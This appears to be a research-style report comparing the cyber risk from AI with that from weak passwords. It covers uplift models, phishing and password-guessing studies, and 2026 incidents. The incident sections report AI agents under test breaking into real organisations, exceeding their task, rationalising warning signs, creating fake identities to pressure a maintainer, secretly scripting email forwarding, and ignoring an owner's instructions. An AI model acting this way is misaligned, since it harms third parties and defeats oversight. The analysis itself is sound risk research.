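The researchers estimated an attack's chance of success by breaking it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting in, obtaining more privileges and moving to other machines. In their models an attacker has to succeed at every step, so the chances multiply, and AI can make an attack much more likely to succeed by making each step a little easier. For example, if an attack has five steps and each works 60% of the time, about 8% of attempts succeed. If AI raises each step to 70%, about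 17% succeed.

No data directly link an AI system's abilities to the success of real attacks, so the researchers asked experts to judge the link from two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench contains 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The researchers typically asked how likely a given attacker would be to complete a given step with an AI system that could solve all tasks up to a certain difficulty. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which is a serious gap for the phishing scenario, which had the largest estimated uplift.

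The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert considered ten factors at five levels of AI capability, making 50 combinations. For each one, they gave a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, and said how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop and gave final estimates. Because this took so long, the human panel covered only ransomware against small firms. For the other scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to simulate five specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. To combine the estimates, a computer repeatedly drew values at random from the experts' ranges and multiplied them.

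None of the four factors explained most of the uplift across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. When explaining its estimates, Claude cited the risk of attracting the police and the lack of infrastructure for more attacks.

The researchers assume that every attacker makes full use of AI, gets around any safeguards, and faces defenders who do not respond. These assumptions push the estimates up. The researchers note that the models could include a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but they left it out because they judged that determined attackers could already get around most safeguards.

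### Why the risk appeared to fall in two scenarios

The estimated risk fell for ransomware against large firms and for espionage. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. In its explanations, Claude described current AI tools as likely to mislead skilled attackers or slow them down in some cases. Claude also tended to give ranges that were too narrow. Many baseline ranges were lopsided, with a small chance of a very large value. Although the prompts included these ranges, Claude often returned narrower, more symmetric ones, which can lower the average even when the best guess goes up.

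The formula that the study uses for quantities such as the loss per attack shows why. From the lowest value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest value *b*, it gives

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6.

For example, the baseline loss might range from $0.5 million to $12 million, with a most likely value of $1 million and a mean of $2.75 million. The estimate with AI might range from $0.6 million to $1.8 million, with a most likely value of $1.1 million and a mean of $1.13 million. The most likely loss has risen by 10%, but the mean has fallen by 59%, only because the new range leaves out the rare $12 million loss. The two falls are therefore weak evidence that AI made these attacks less dangerous.

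The same problem affects the scenarios that matter most for a comparison with passwords. None of the nine attacks is built around guessing a weak password, but two depend on stolen logins. When criminals used bought logins to steal data, AI increased the number of attacks by one of the two largest ratios in the study, but did not improve their chance of success. The unchanged chance of success is plausible because a working login leaves less for AI to improve, although the attacker still has to find and copy the data. But it could also be partly a result of Claude's narrow ranges, which the researchers say caused some of the falls in individual factors.

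Most of the harm from criminals who steal and sell logins comes later, when a buyer uses a login in another attack. The researchers modelled the theft in detail but estimated the later harm only roughly, and they considered only buyers who used the logins for ransomware.

### How far the simulated experts can be trusted

Human and simulated experts both estimated the risk of ransomware against small firms. The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the loss per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps grow when the factors are multiplied. If two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is about one-eleventh as large. In the full comparison, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were in some cases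 more than ten times the simulated ones. A few very high estimates pulled up the human average.

The right answer is unknown, so it is unclear which group was closer. Both groups made errors. One human expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Claude sometimes estimated less uplift for an AI system that could solve harder tasks, even though the prompt specified that this system could also solve all the easier ones.

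A later test suggests that simulated experts do not always give lower estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared estimates from several AI models with those of human panels in earlier SaferAI work. Claude Opus 4.1 estimated higher risks than the humans but ranked the tasks in the same order. Its estimates differed from those of one panel by an average of 12.8 percentage points. Simulated experts may therefore be better at ranking risks than at estimating their size. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that the method was new and lacked validation, but they still wanted to test it because few people know both AI and the relevant field, and consulting them is expensive.

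Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. Comparisons between the nine scenarios still need some care, because Claude tends to narrow the ranges, which lowers the estimate most where the baseline is most skewed.

A critic raised a more basic objection in the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online post about the study. He argued that it might be better to ask experts directly how much damage they expect, because multiplying separate factors leaves out how people react. For example, a profitable attack attracts more attackers, and firms that lose too much money improve their defences. The researcher who replied agreed that leaving out these reactions was probably the model's biggest drawback. But he defended the narrower questions because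 experts find them easier to answer and the answers show where the risk comes from and where experts disagree. The critic's objection seems strong for forecasts of total damage, but it matters less for finding out which step of an attack AI makes easier.

### What attackers asked Claude to do

For its 2026 report, Verizon worked with Anthropic to examine what attackers had asked an AI system to do. Anthropic supplied data on 793 users it had taken action against for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and February 2026, and classified their requests using the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques. The median attacker sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of these users as a high or critical risk.

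To find out whether AI was giving attackers unusual abilities, Verizon counted how many known malicious programs and hacking tools already used each technique. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the roughly 9,900 observations of AI-assisted malware involved a technique with at most one known example. Most of these attackers were using AI for things that existing tools could already do, such as hiding the purpose of a file or deleting traces of an intrusion. AI could still have let more people attempt attacks or let each attacker make more attempts.

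Of the requests about getting into a system, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting software flaws. But phishing's share of the breaches Verizon recorded has barely changed in recent years. Verizon suggests that AI may help less experienced groups write better English without making their emails more successful against organisations. It adds that AI could have made fraud against individuals more successful, which its breach data would not show.

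This evidence covers only users whom one company caught, and they may be less skilled than those who escaped notice or ran a model on their own computers. It also records requests for help, which may not have led to successful attacks. Because Anthropic sorted requests into an existing catalogue, a completely new technique would have no category of its own. The count of techniques does not show how an attacker combines them. Verizon notes that the most sophisticated cases differed less in their techniques than in how attackers chained many steps together or let an AI agent choose targets.

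The data also end before the strongest models of 2026 came into use, and Verizon warned that its assessment might be out of date by the time it was published. The finding that attackers mostly used known techniques therefore applies to attackers using the models of 2025 and early 2026. Newer models may have changed this.

### How far newer models have moved on

The SaferAI study assumed that attackers had the best AI of its time, which it defined as a system able to solve 55% of the Cybench tasks, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done, and 12.5% of those in BountyBench, as a coding agent from OpenAI had done. Models have since gone well beyond this level. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that this model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum on many of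 the benchmarks first used to compare them, so those benchmarks barely distinguished the two. Newer benchmarks, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, revealed a large gap. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws in code.

SaferAI's estimates for an AI system that solves every benchmark task are therefore probably a better guide to 2026 than its estimates for the AI of 2025, at least for the factors tied to Cybench. But once a system solves every task, SaferAI's risk estimates cannot rise any further, even if the system becomes more capable.

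The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures progress by the length of the cybersecurity tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability. The tasks test skills such as finding flaws in websites and working out how a program functions. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI bases each task's length on how long a cybersecurity expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

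In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months, which is slightly less than a threefold increase in a year. By the time Mythos Preview arrived, the doubling time had shortened to about 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase in a year. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were far above even the faster trend. It was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. The two models had also reached the limits of AISI's tasks, so their exact values are very uncertain. Claude Mythos later became the first model to complete all of AISI's simulated cyberattacks.

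These results are strong evidence that AI systems can now carry out longer and harder pieces of hacking than SaferAI assumed, but they do not measure how much AI adds to real attacks. AISI notes that its narrow tasks cover only some of the abilities a real attack requires, and that models work on them in self-contained setups. A model's score also does not show how many criminals can get access to it, or how quickly firms will use the same models to find and fix their own flaws. If AI mainly improves the exploitation of software flaws, the extra risk will be greatest for unpatched systems, whatever passwords their users choose.

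### Whether AI can crack passwords

Claims that AI can crack passwords in seconds usually trace back to PassGAN, a password guesser that Hitaj, Gasti and colleagues presented in 2017. It consists of two neural networks. One generates possible passwords, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real, leaked ones. Training against the second network teaches the first to imitate the passwords people choose. Conventional cracking programs such as Hashcat take a list of words and known passwords and apply rules to them, such as capitalising the first letter or adding a year at the end.

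In *PassGAN*, Hitaj and colleagues reported that PassGAN's and Hashcat's guesses together recovered 51% to 73% more passwords than Hashcat's alone. The combined list also contained more guesses, and a longer list of Hashcat rules might have found some of the additional passwords, so the result does not show that PassGAN is the better tool.

PassGAN became widely known in April 2023, when Home Security Heroes, a website about security products, claimed that PassGAN could crack 51% of common passwords in less than a minute and any seven-character password, even with symbols, in less than six minutes. Cracking seven-character passwords this quickly does not require AI. A standard keyboard has 95 printable characters, so there are 95⁷, or about 7 × 10¹³, possible passwords of this length. Trying all of them in six minutes takes about 190 billion guesses a second. Ordinary cracking software can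 reach this speed with a few graphics cards on passwords stored with a fast hash.

The 51% figure is harder to interpret. Home Security Heroes tested passwords from RockYou, a large 2009 leak that Hitaj and colleagues had also used to train PassGAN. Unless the testers excluded the training passwords, PassGAN was tested on some of the passwords it had been trained on. The figure also needs a baseline, which is the share of these passwords that Hashcat would have cracked in a minute on the same computer. Without that baseline, the figure shows that many people choose bad passwords, but not how much AI adds.

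Newer password guessers use the same kind of model as chatbots. Rando, Perez-Cruz and Hitaj (2023) trained a language model, PassGPT, on leaked passwords and found that it guessed twice as many previously unseen passwords as earlier AI guessers like PassGAN. But how much it helps attackers depends on how it compares with the best conventional tools, which they already have.

Both programs are mainly useful for offline cracking. An AI system can add little on a login page that follows NIST's limit of 100 wrong attempts, because anyone can find a list of the 100 most common passwords. Better guesses could matter more offline if the site used a slow hash, but they don't help against a random password, which has no pattern for a model to learn. AI agents can also try common passwords on many systems automatically, as they have in some real campaigns, but this takes no skill at guessing.

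An attacker who knows something about the victim can do much better within the limit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Targeted Online Password Guessing*, tested guessers that used a person's details and their password from another site. Within 100 guesses, the best one guessed the passwords of as many as 73% of ordinary users. The guessers relied on statistics about how people reuse and alter their passwords, without a large language model. If a conventional method already succeeds 73% of the time, a perfect AI guesser could raise the success rate by a factor of only about 1.4. The attacker mainly needs the victim's old password for this attack, so the best protection is not to reuse it.

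### A trial of AI-written phishing

AI has a stronger effect on phishing, where the attacker does not have to guess the password. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested this by emailing 101 volunteers and counting how many clicked a link. Their tool used AI models to search for public information about each person and write a personal email. The information was accurate and useful for 88% of the participants and wrong for 4%. Other participants received an ordinary phishing email, an email written by human experts, or one that the AI system wrote with some human help.

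| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written entirely by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

How much AI helps an attacker depends on what the attacker would have sent otherwise. The AI-written email was 4.5 times as likely to get a click as an ordinary phishing email, but no more likely than an expert's. AI therefore greatly helps criminals who could not have written a convincing personal email themselves, and mostly saves time for those who could.

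The trial was small. If the participants were divided about equally, each group had about 25 people, and the 54% figure has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. That is enough to show that the personal emails worked better than the ordinary ones, but not that AI and human experts were equally good. Clicking also doesn't give the attacker a password unless the victim then enters it on the fake page, and a passkey would not work there.

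The trial's result and Verizon's finding that phishing's share of breaches has barely moved may both be right. Skilled attackers may have replaced emails that already worked with AI-written ones, and a constant share can hide a growing number of cases. Many criminals may also not yet have used tools as capable as the one in the trial. Heiding and colleagues expected much of AI's benefit to attackers to come from lower costs, and calculated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when an attacker targets many people. If they are right, AI would mainly increase the number of attempts per attacker, which was never the largest factor in SaferAI's estimates.

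## Incidents caused by AI agents and workplace AI use

Uplift measures how much AI helps attackers, so it cannot cover incidents that have no attacker. In the most serious AI incidents of 2026, nobody had decided to attack the victims. AI agents broke into the live systems of outside organisations while trying to complete hacking exercises that developers were using to test them.

The four-factor formula gives the wrong answer for such cases. The number of attackers is zero, so the yearly loss comes out as zero whatever the agents do. The uplift ratio is undefined, because it would mean dividing by a baseline of zero. (A human tester can also attack the wrong address by mistake, so the true baseline may be slightly higher, but studies of attackers do not count such mistakes.) Each of SaferAI's nine scenarios starts with a human attacker, so none of them includes accidents of this kind. Accidents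 need a different formula:

yearly loss = agent runs × chance of a break-in per run × loss per break-in.

The known incidents provide some information about the last two factors, nearly all of it from tests. These incidents do not include attacks that people direct, such as the one in TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, where a startup chose the target and used its agents to attack it.

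### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes a break-in by an autonomous AI agent system. The company could not identify the system's owner and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

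In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says it was testing how well two models could find and exploit software flaws. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. The other, which caused most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. From 8 July, the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them solve the exercise. Between 10 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face by combining flaws in its systems with logins that its users had left exposed in public.

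The agents ran their own code on 41 data-processing servers, gained full control of at least one machine, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from the first server to administrator-level access in several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, but it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. Neither company has given a figure for the cost.

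The agents also used an account at another, unnamed company, again with a login that was already public, and a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online. Modal's technology chief told Reuters that the program let anyone on the internet run code without logging in (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, 2026). Much of the agents' access therefore came from ordinary security weaknesses, though the agents also found new flaws that an unskilled intruder would have missed.

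Both companies deny that anyone meant harm. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and an employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Intent may matter in court, but the victim has the same clean-up to do with or without it.

OpenAI also had earlier chances to stop the agents, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. In late June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI fixed the flaw they had used and resumed testing on 7 July, one day before agents reached the internet through a different flaw.

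### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into real systems, at three organisations in all.

The exercises were capture-the-flag games, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. The models therefore did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet.

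In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from that company to go further into its systems. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

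Anthropic reports that the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. The company managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in runs that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as these four. It also described the damage in the first case, where Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, as more severe than it had previously reported.

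Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models, in their written reasoning, treated the internet as part of the simulation. To test this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

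If a wrong setting was the whole cause, correcting it removes the danger, but a tendency to disregard warning signs could reappear wherever someone gives the model a hard task and wide access. Anthropic considers this unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to attack anything. It also found that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

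These cases are also less independent than they look, because all four came from exercises built by the same partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a problem in the supply chain for tests rather than four separate failures, and refers to the site's earlier reporting on "three breaches, three labs, one vendor". If so, better control of one supplier could have prevented several of the year's incidents.

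### Cases at Meta and Google, in Australia and in India

There is less evidence on other cases, and most of it comes from the press. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five cases from July and August in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta left their test environments and reached outside organisations. The headline refers to ten organisations, but the article's summary lists five cases and, separately, ten test runs by a British institute. Those runs do not count as affected organisations, and most were not successful break-ins.

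The Australian case became public in September. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that an OpenAI agent hacked a national healthcare database while conducting research. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that the agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server, and that Australia began a forensic investigation. OpenAI has apologised. Writing to a server can be more serious than reading from it, because investigators must then check whether anything on it has changed.

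More reports followed in October and November. On 15 October India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that AI agents being tested had entered Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records. According to Khaleej Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026), none of the victims had detected the intrusions, and the AI companies reported every case. CERT-In named neither the companies nor the victims, so other counts may already include some of these cases. The agency advised organisations to strengthen authentication and remove exposed credentials, according to Yeni Şafak's *India’s cybersecurity agency says AI agents breached its computer systems*. This advice suggests that ordinary weaknesses played a part. The Yeni Şafak headline is misleading because the breached systems belonged to other organisations, not to the agency.

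In the Google case, about 40 agents run by the research company Trajectory Labs began probing Epoch AI's live website on 20 October for administrators' logins and confidential test results. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, Trajectory Labs had deliberately given them an impossible task, to find answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and had repeatedly told them never to give up. Epoch AI noticed the activity and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. Trajectory Labs said the model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this independently. The case is good evidence that agents under pressure may go beyond their task, although the pressure here was extreme.

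Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that on 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. The agent never ran them, so there was no victim. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behavior was a side effect of training meant to protect models against malicious instructions.

### The UK institute's 122 test runs

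The closest thing to a measured rate comes from AISI, which ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorized actions by agents on the live internet, spread over 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

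AISI gives the number of runs for the two models involved, which allows a breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The 8% is an average over very different models, and would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often. The 21% is less certain than it would be if the 43 runs had been independent, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity.

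AISI had also created conditions that an ordinary user would rarely meet. The agents had open internet access and orders to break into something, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents also took actions that weren't permitted in some correctly configured runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had granted internet access deliberately, whereas in Anthropic's own tests it was a mistake.

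A rate measured under these conditions is a conditional probability, and it can enter an overall estimate only with the weight of those conditions:

overall chance per run = (share of runs under test conditions × 8%) + (share of other runs × chance in other runs).

For a company whose agents only sort invoices and answer customers, the first term is zero. The second term depends on a probability that AISI did not measure. Applying the 8% figure to 10,000 office tasks would predict about 820 incidents, which is hard to believe given that AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

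Incident rates vary widely even between tests. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12. Most of this gap probably comes from what the researchers counted. AISI included failed attempts, and all its agents were online, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins among runs in which the internet might have been reachable.

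A company that doesn't use AI agents still faces this risk. Neither the project's maintainer nor the security company that scanned Anthropic's package had asked an agent to do anything. Their exposure depends on how many risky tests other people run and how well those people isolate the tests.

Some evidence now comes from ordinary use, and the incidents are milder. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, from November, cites a Reuters review of internal Meta posts, more than 24 of which reported that the company's Muse agent had acted without being asked. One employee noticed that Muse had read private messages in Signal, an encrypted messaging app, after it reminded them to answer one. Meta called these isolated incidents. NewCore, which sells security for AI agents, counted 31 attempts in five days by two of xAI's Grok Bot agents to get into apps on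 its employees' accounts. One of the agents kept trying after its owner had told it four times not to act on its own. None of the attempts reached any data.

### Data leaks through workplace AI

Workplace leaks usually come from employees' ordinary use of AI, without an attack or a disobedient agent. For example, when an employee pastes a contract into a chatbot to get a summary, the text goes to another company's computers. Verizon's 2026 report found that regular AI users had risen from 15% to 45% of employees, and that use of unapproved AI tools had become the third most common non-malicious insider action in its data-loss records. If each user broke the rules as often as before, tripling the number of users would triple the number of violations.

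A violation of the AI policy causes a loss only if the prompt contains sensitive material, someone who should not have it obtains it, and that person uses it in a way that costs the company money. As an invented example, suppose that employees break the policy 10,000 times a year and 3,000 of the prompts contain sensitive material. If one in 1,000 of these reaches a person who misuses it, at a cost of $50,000 each time, the average yearly loss is $150,000. If the figure is one in 10,000, the loss is $15,000, and if it is one in 100, it is $1.5 million. The number of violations is the same in each case, so it is a poor measure of the loss on its own.

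Sending personal data to an outside company may itself breach a law or contract, and that breach can cost money even if the data goes no further. Daniel Card, a consultant quoted by ITPro, raises this concern about firms that connect language models to their systems.

AI coding assistants can expose data that an employee never chose to share. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an engineer who asked an assistant to check some software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a file for one access token it needed, but the file also held live passwords and a token for the personnel system. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant sent the whole file to an outside AI service. NordLayer, a security vendor, discovered the exposure and reported no misuse of the passwords. The company could still prevent a loss by changing them.

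Weak passwords also break a company's rules without causing a loss by themselves. A fair comparison is therefore between risky prompts and weak passwords, or between confirmed AI leaks and confirmed break-ins. Comparing rule violations in one category with confirmed incidents in the other exaggerates the risk from the first. For example, comparing thousands of risky prompts with a few dozen break-ins makes AI look worse than it is.

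### Gaps in the record

Most of the known incidents came to light because an AI company chose to look for them and publish what it found. Hugging Face and Epoch AI noticed the intruders themselves, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not, and neither had any of the Indian victims. A developer that keeps poor logs or doesn't publish its findings would add nothing to the record. Companies that use agents may also miss incidents. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security firm, told ITPro that without good monitoring, a company's agents could be doing unwanted things unnoticed.

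METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported after an initial scan that it had no evidence of its test agents hacking third parties. Outside attackers caused its two notable security incidents of the year, and in one of them stole an API key, a code that works much like a password.

Incident databases do not yet count these events consistently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents with summaries written by AI. It has one entry dated 30 July on Anthropic's breaches, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), and another dated 1 September, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The same disclosure can count as two, three or six incidents, depending on whether the count is of entries, organisations or test runs.

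Verizon's latest breach statistics end in October 2025, before any of these incidents. When later incidents reach its dataset, analysts will have to decide who acted. The July intrusion looks like hacking by an outsider from Hugging Face's side, and the company described it that way until 21 July. Anthropic's cases began with an error, as seen from the testers' side. Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, prefers to treat agents as insiders because they can work with legitimate credentials. Verizon leaves errors and insider misuse out of its figures on how attackers get in, so an incident's category would determine whether it appears in those figures.

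People can also blame AI for incidents it did not cause. After technical failures in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US aviation regulator, the US homeland security secretary relayed a suggestion that superintelligent AI might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators traced the regulator's disruption to a router installation. JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug, and Microsoft reported a shortage of network capacity.

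### A small risk or an early one

The known damage strongly suggests that the risk is small. In a year of very heavy testing, the public record contains perhaps a dozen incidents, depending on how one counts. They exposed credentials, code and some personal data, and forced several organisations to clean up. None is known to have closed a company or exposed data on the scale of the Danish breach. The developers know what went wrong in most cases and can fix much of it by isolating their tests properly. Legal costs may add to the damage. A dozen states, including California, are suing OpenAI over its safety measures, and California cites the Hugging Face intrusion in its complaint of 17 November.

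Those who see an early risk point to what the agents were able to do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the July events as a significant loss of control because the agents also took over part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and the period it covers has not yet ended. AISI offers more direct evidence. It found that in several of its cases only an alert human stopped the agent from succeeding, and there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

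The low damage so far is weak evidence against the second view, because less than a year of incidents is a poor basis for judging the risk of rare disasters. But there is some sign of improvement in Anthropic's simulated repeat of the PyPI scenario, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

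If the improvement carries over to real systems, the chance of an incident per run has fallen to about three eighths of what it was. If the number of comparable runs grew tenfold over the same period, there would still be almost four times as many incidents (10 × 0.375 = 3.75), before counting any change in the damage each one does. Whether the risk grows therefore depends on how quickly developers make agents safer compared with how quickly people start using them, and on how much access people give the agents.

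## Incidents that involve both AI and weak passwords

Some of the AI agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026 got in through weak passwords or exposed logins. These incidents make it hard to rank passwords against AI by the harm each causes, because such a ranking assumes that each incident has one cause. If an incident needed both an AI system and a bad login, removing either would have prevented it, so all of the harm could be attributed to either one. Better passwords would largely remove the threat from unskilled attackers who use AI to try bad logins in bulk, but would do much less against attackers who can turn to software flaws or deception.

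### The FortiGate campaign

FortiGate is a line of firewalls, devices that control traffic between a company's network and the internet. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes how one Russian-speaking attacker, or a very small group, got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker searched the internet for the firewalls' management pages and tried commonly reused passwords on them. The logins required only a password, and AWS saw no sign that the attacker used a flaw in the FortiGate software.

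The attacker found more passwords in the firewalls' configuration files and used them to enter the networks behind the firewalls. At several organisations, the attacker copied the complete database of network logins. The attacker also targeted backup servers, possibly in preparation for ransomware.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services in this work to plan attacks, write tools and sort the stolen files, and once gave an AI service a full map of a victim's network, including working logins, and asked how to get further in. AWS rates the attacker's skill as low to medium and judges that a campaign of this size would previously have taken a larger and more skilled team. The evidence for how the attacker used AI is unusually direct, because the attacker left plans, code and victims' data on a publicly accessible server, but what the attacker could have done without AI is a matter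 of judgement. Gary McKinnon needed only an ordinary program to search for bad passwords on government machines more than twenty years earlier.

AI was probably necessary for the scale of the campaign and for some of the work inside the networks, but not for any one of the 600 logins. Each login depended on a weak password, a missing second factor and a management page open to the internet, so a company could have kept the attacker out by fixing any one of the three. There were fewer than 600 victims because some groups of firewalls belonged to a single organisation or service provider.

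### An experimental AI worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so people could stop them by patching the flaws those attacks used. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to work out an attack for each machine it reaches. Anyone can download the model and run it on a single high-end graphics card, so no AI company could stop the worm by closing an account.

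The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average it correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator's rights on 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). Guan and colleagues say it gained administrator's rights on 73.8% of the network, and news of the experiment spread as "nearly three-quarters", but 73.8% is 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 identified weaknesses.

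These percentages do not predict what would happen in a real company, because the researchers planted at least one weakness on every machine, such as an old software flaw, a default password or a wrong setting. They installed no antivirus program or active firewall, and every machine could reach every other. The experiment therefore measured how well the worm exploits existing weaknesses, not how often it would find one in a well-kept network. The worm also spread slowly compared with other worms, taking about five days to reach half the network.

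The worm had several ways to break into machines, and passwords were not the most reliable. On average across the machines, attacks on flaws in network services succeeded 63% of the time, while attacks on logins, web applications and Windows machines each succeeded between 34% and 49% of the time. An attack on a login often depended on whether the worm had already found the right password on another machine. Copies of the worm shared the passwords they found, so a password reused across the network could give them access to machines that had no other weakness in common.

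The University of Melbourne's *Why we keep replaying the classics* treats the experiment as a reminder that updates, strong passwords and MFA remain the most effective everyday defences. That may well be right, but the experiment did not test it, because no machine had all of these defences. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues from how the worm spreads that patching, cancelling stolen logins and dividing a network into separate parts would still block its paths. This depends on defenders doing all three, since a machine with an excellent password and one unpatched flaw would still be open to the worm.

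### The McDonald's hiring chatbot

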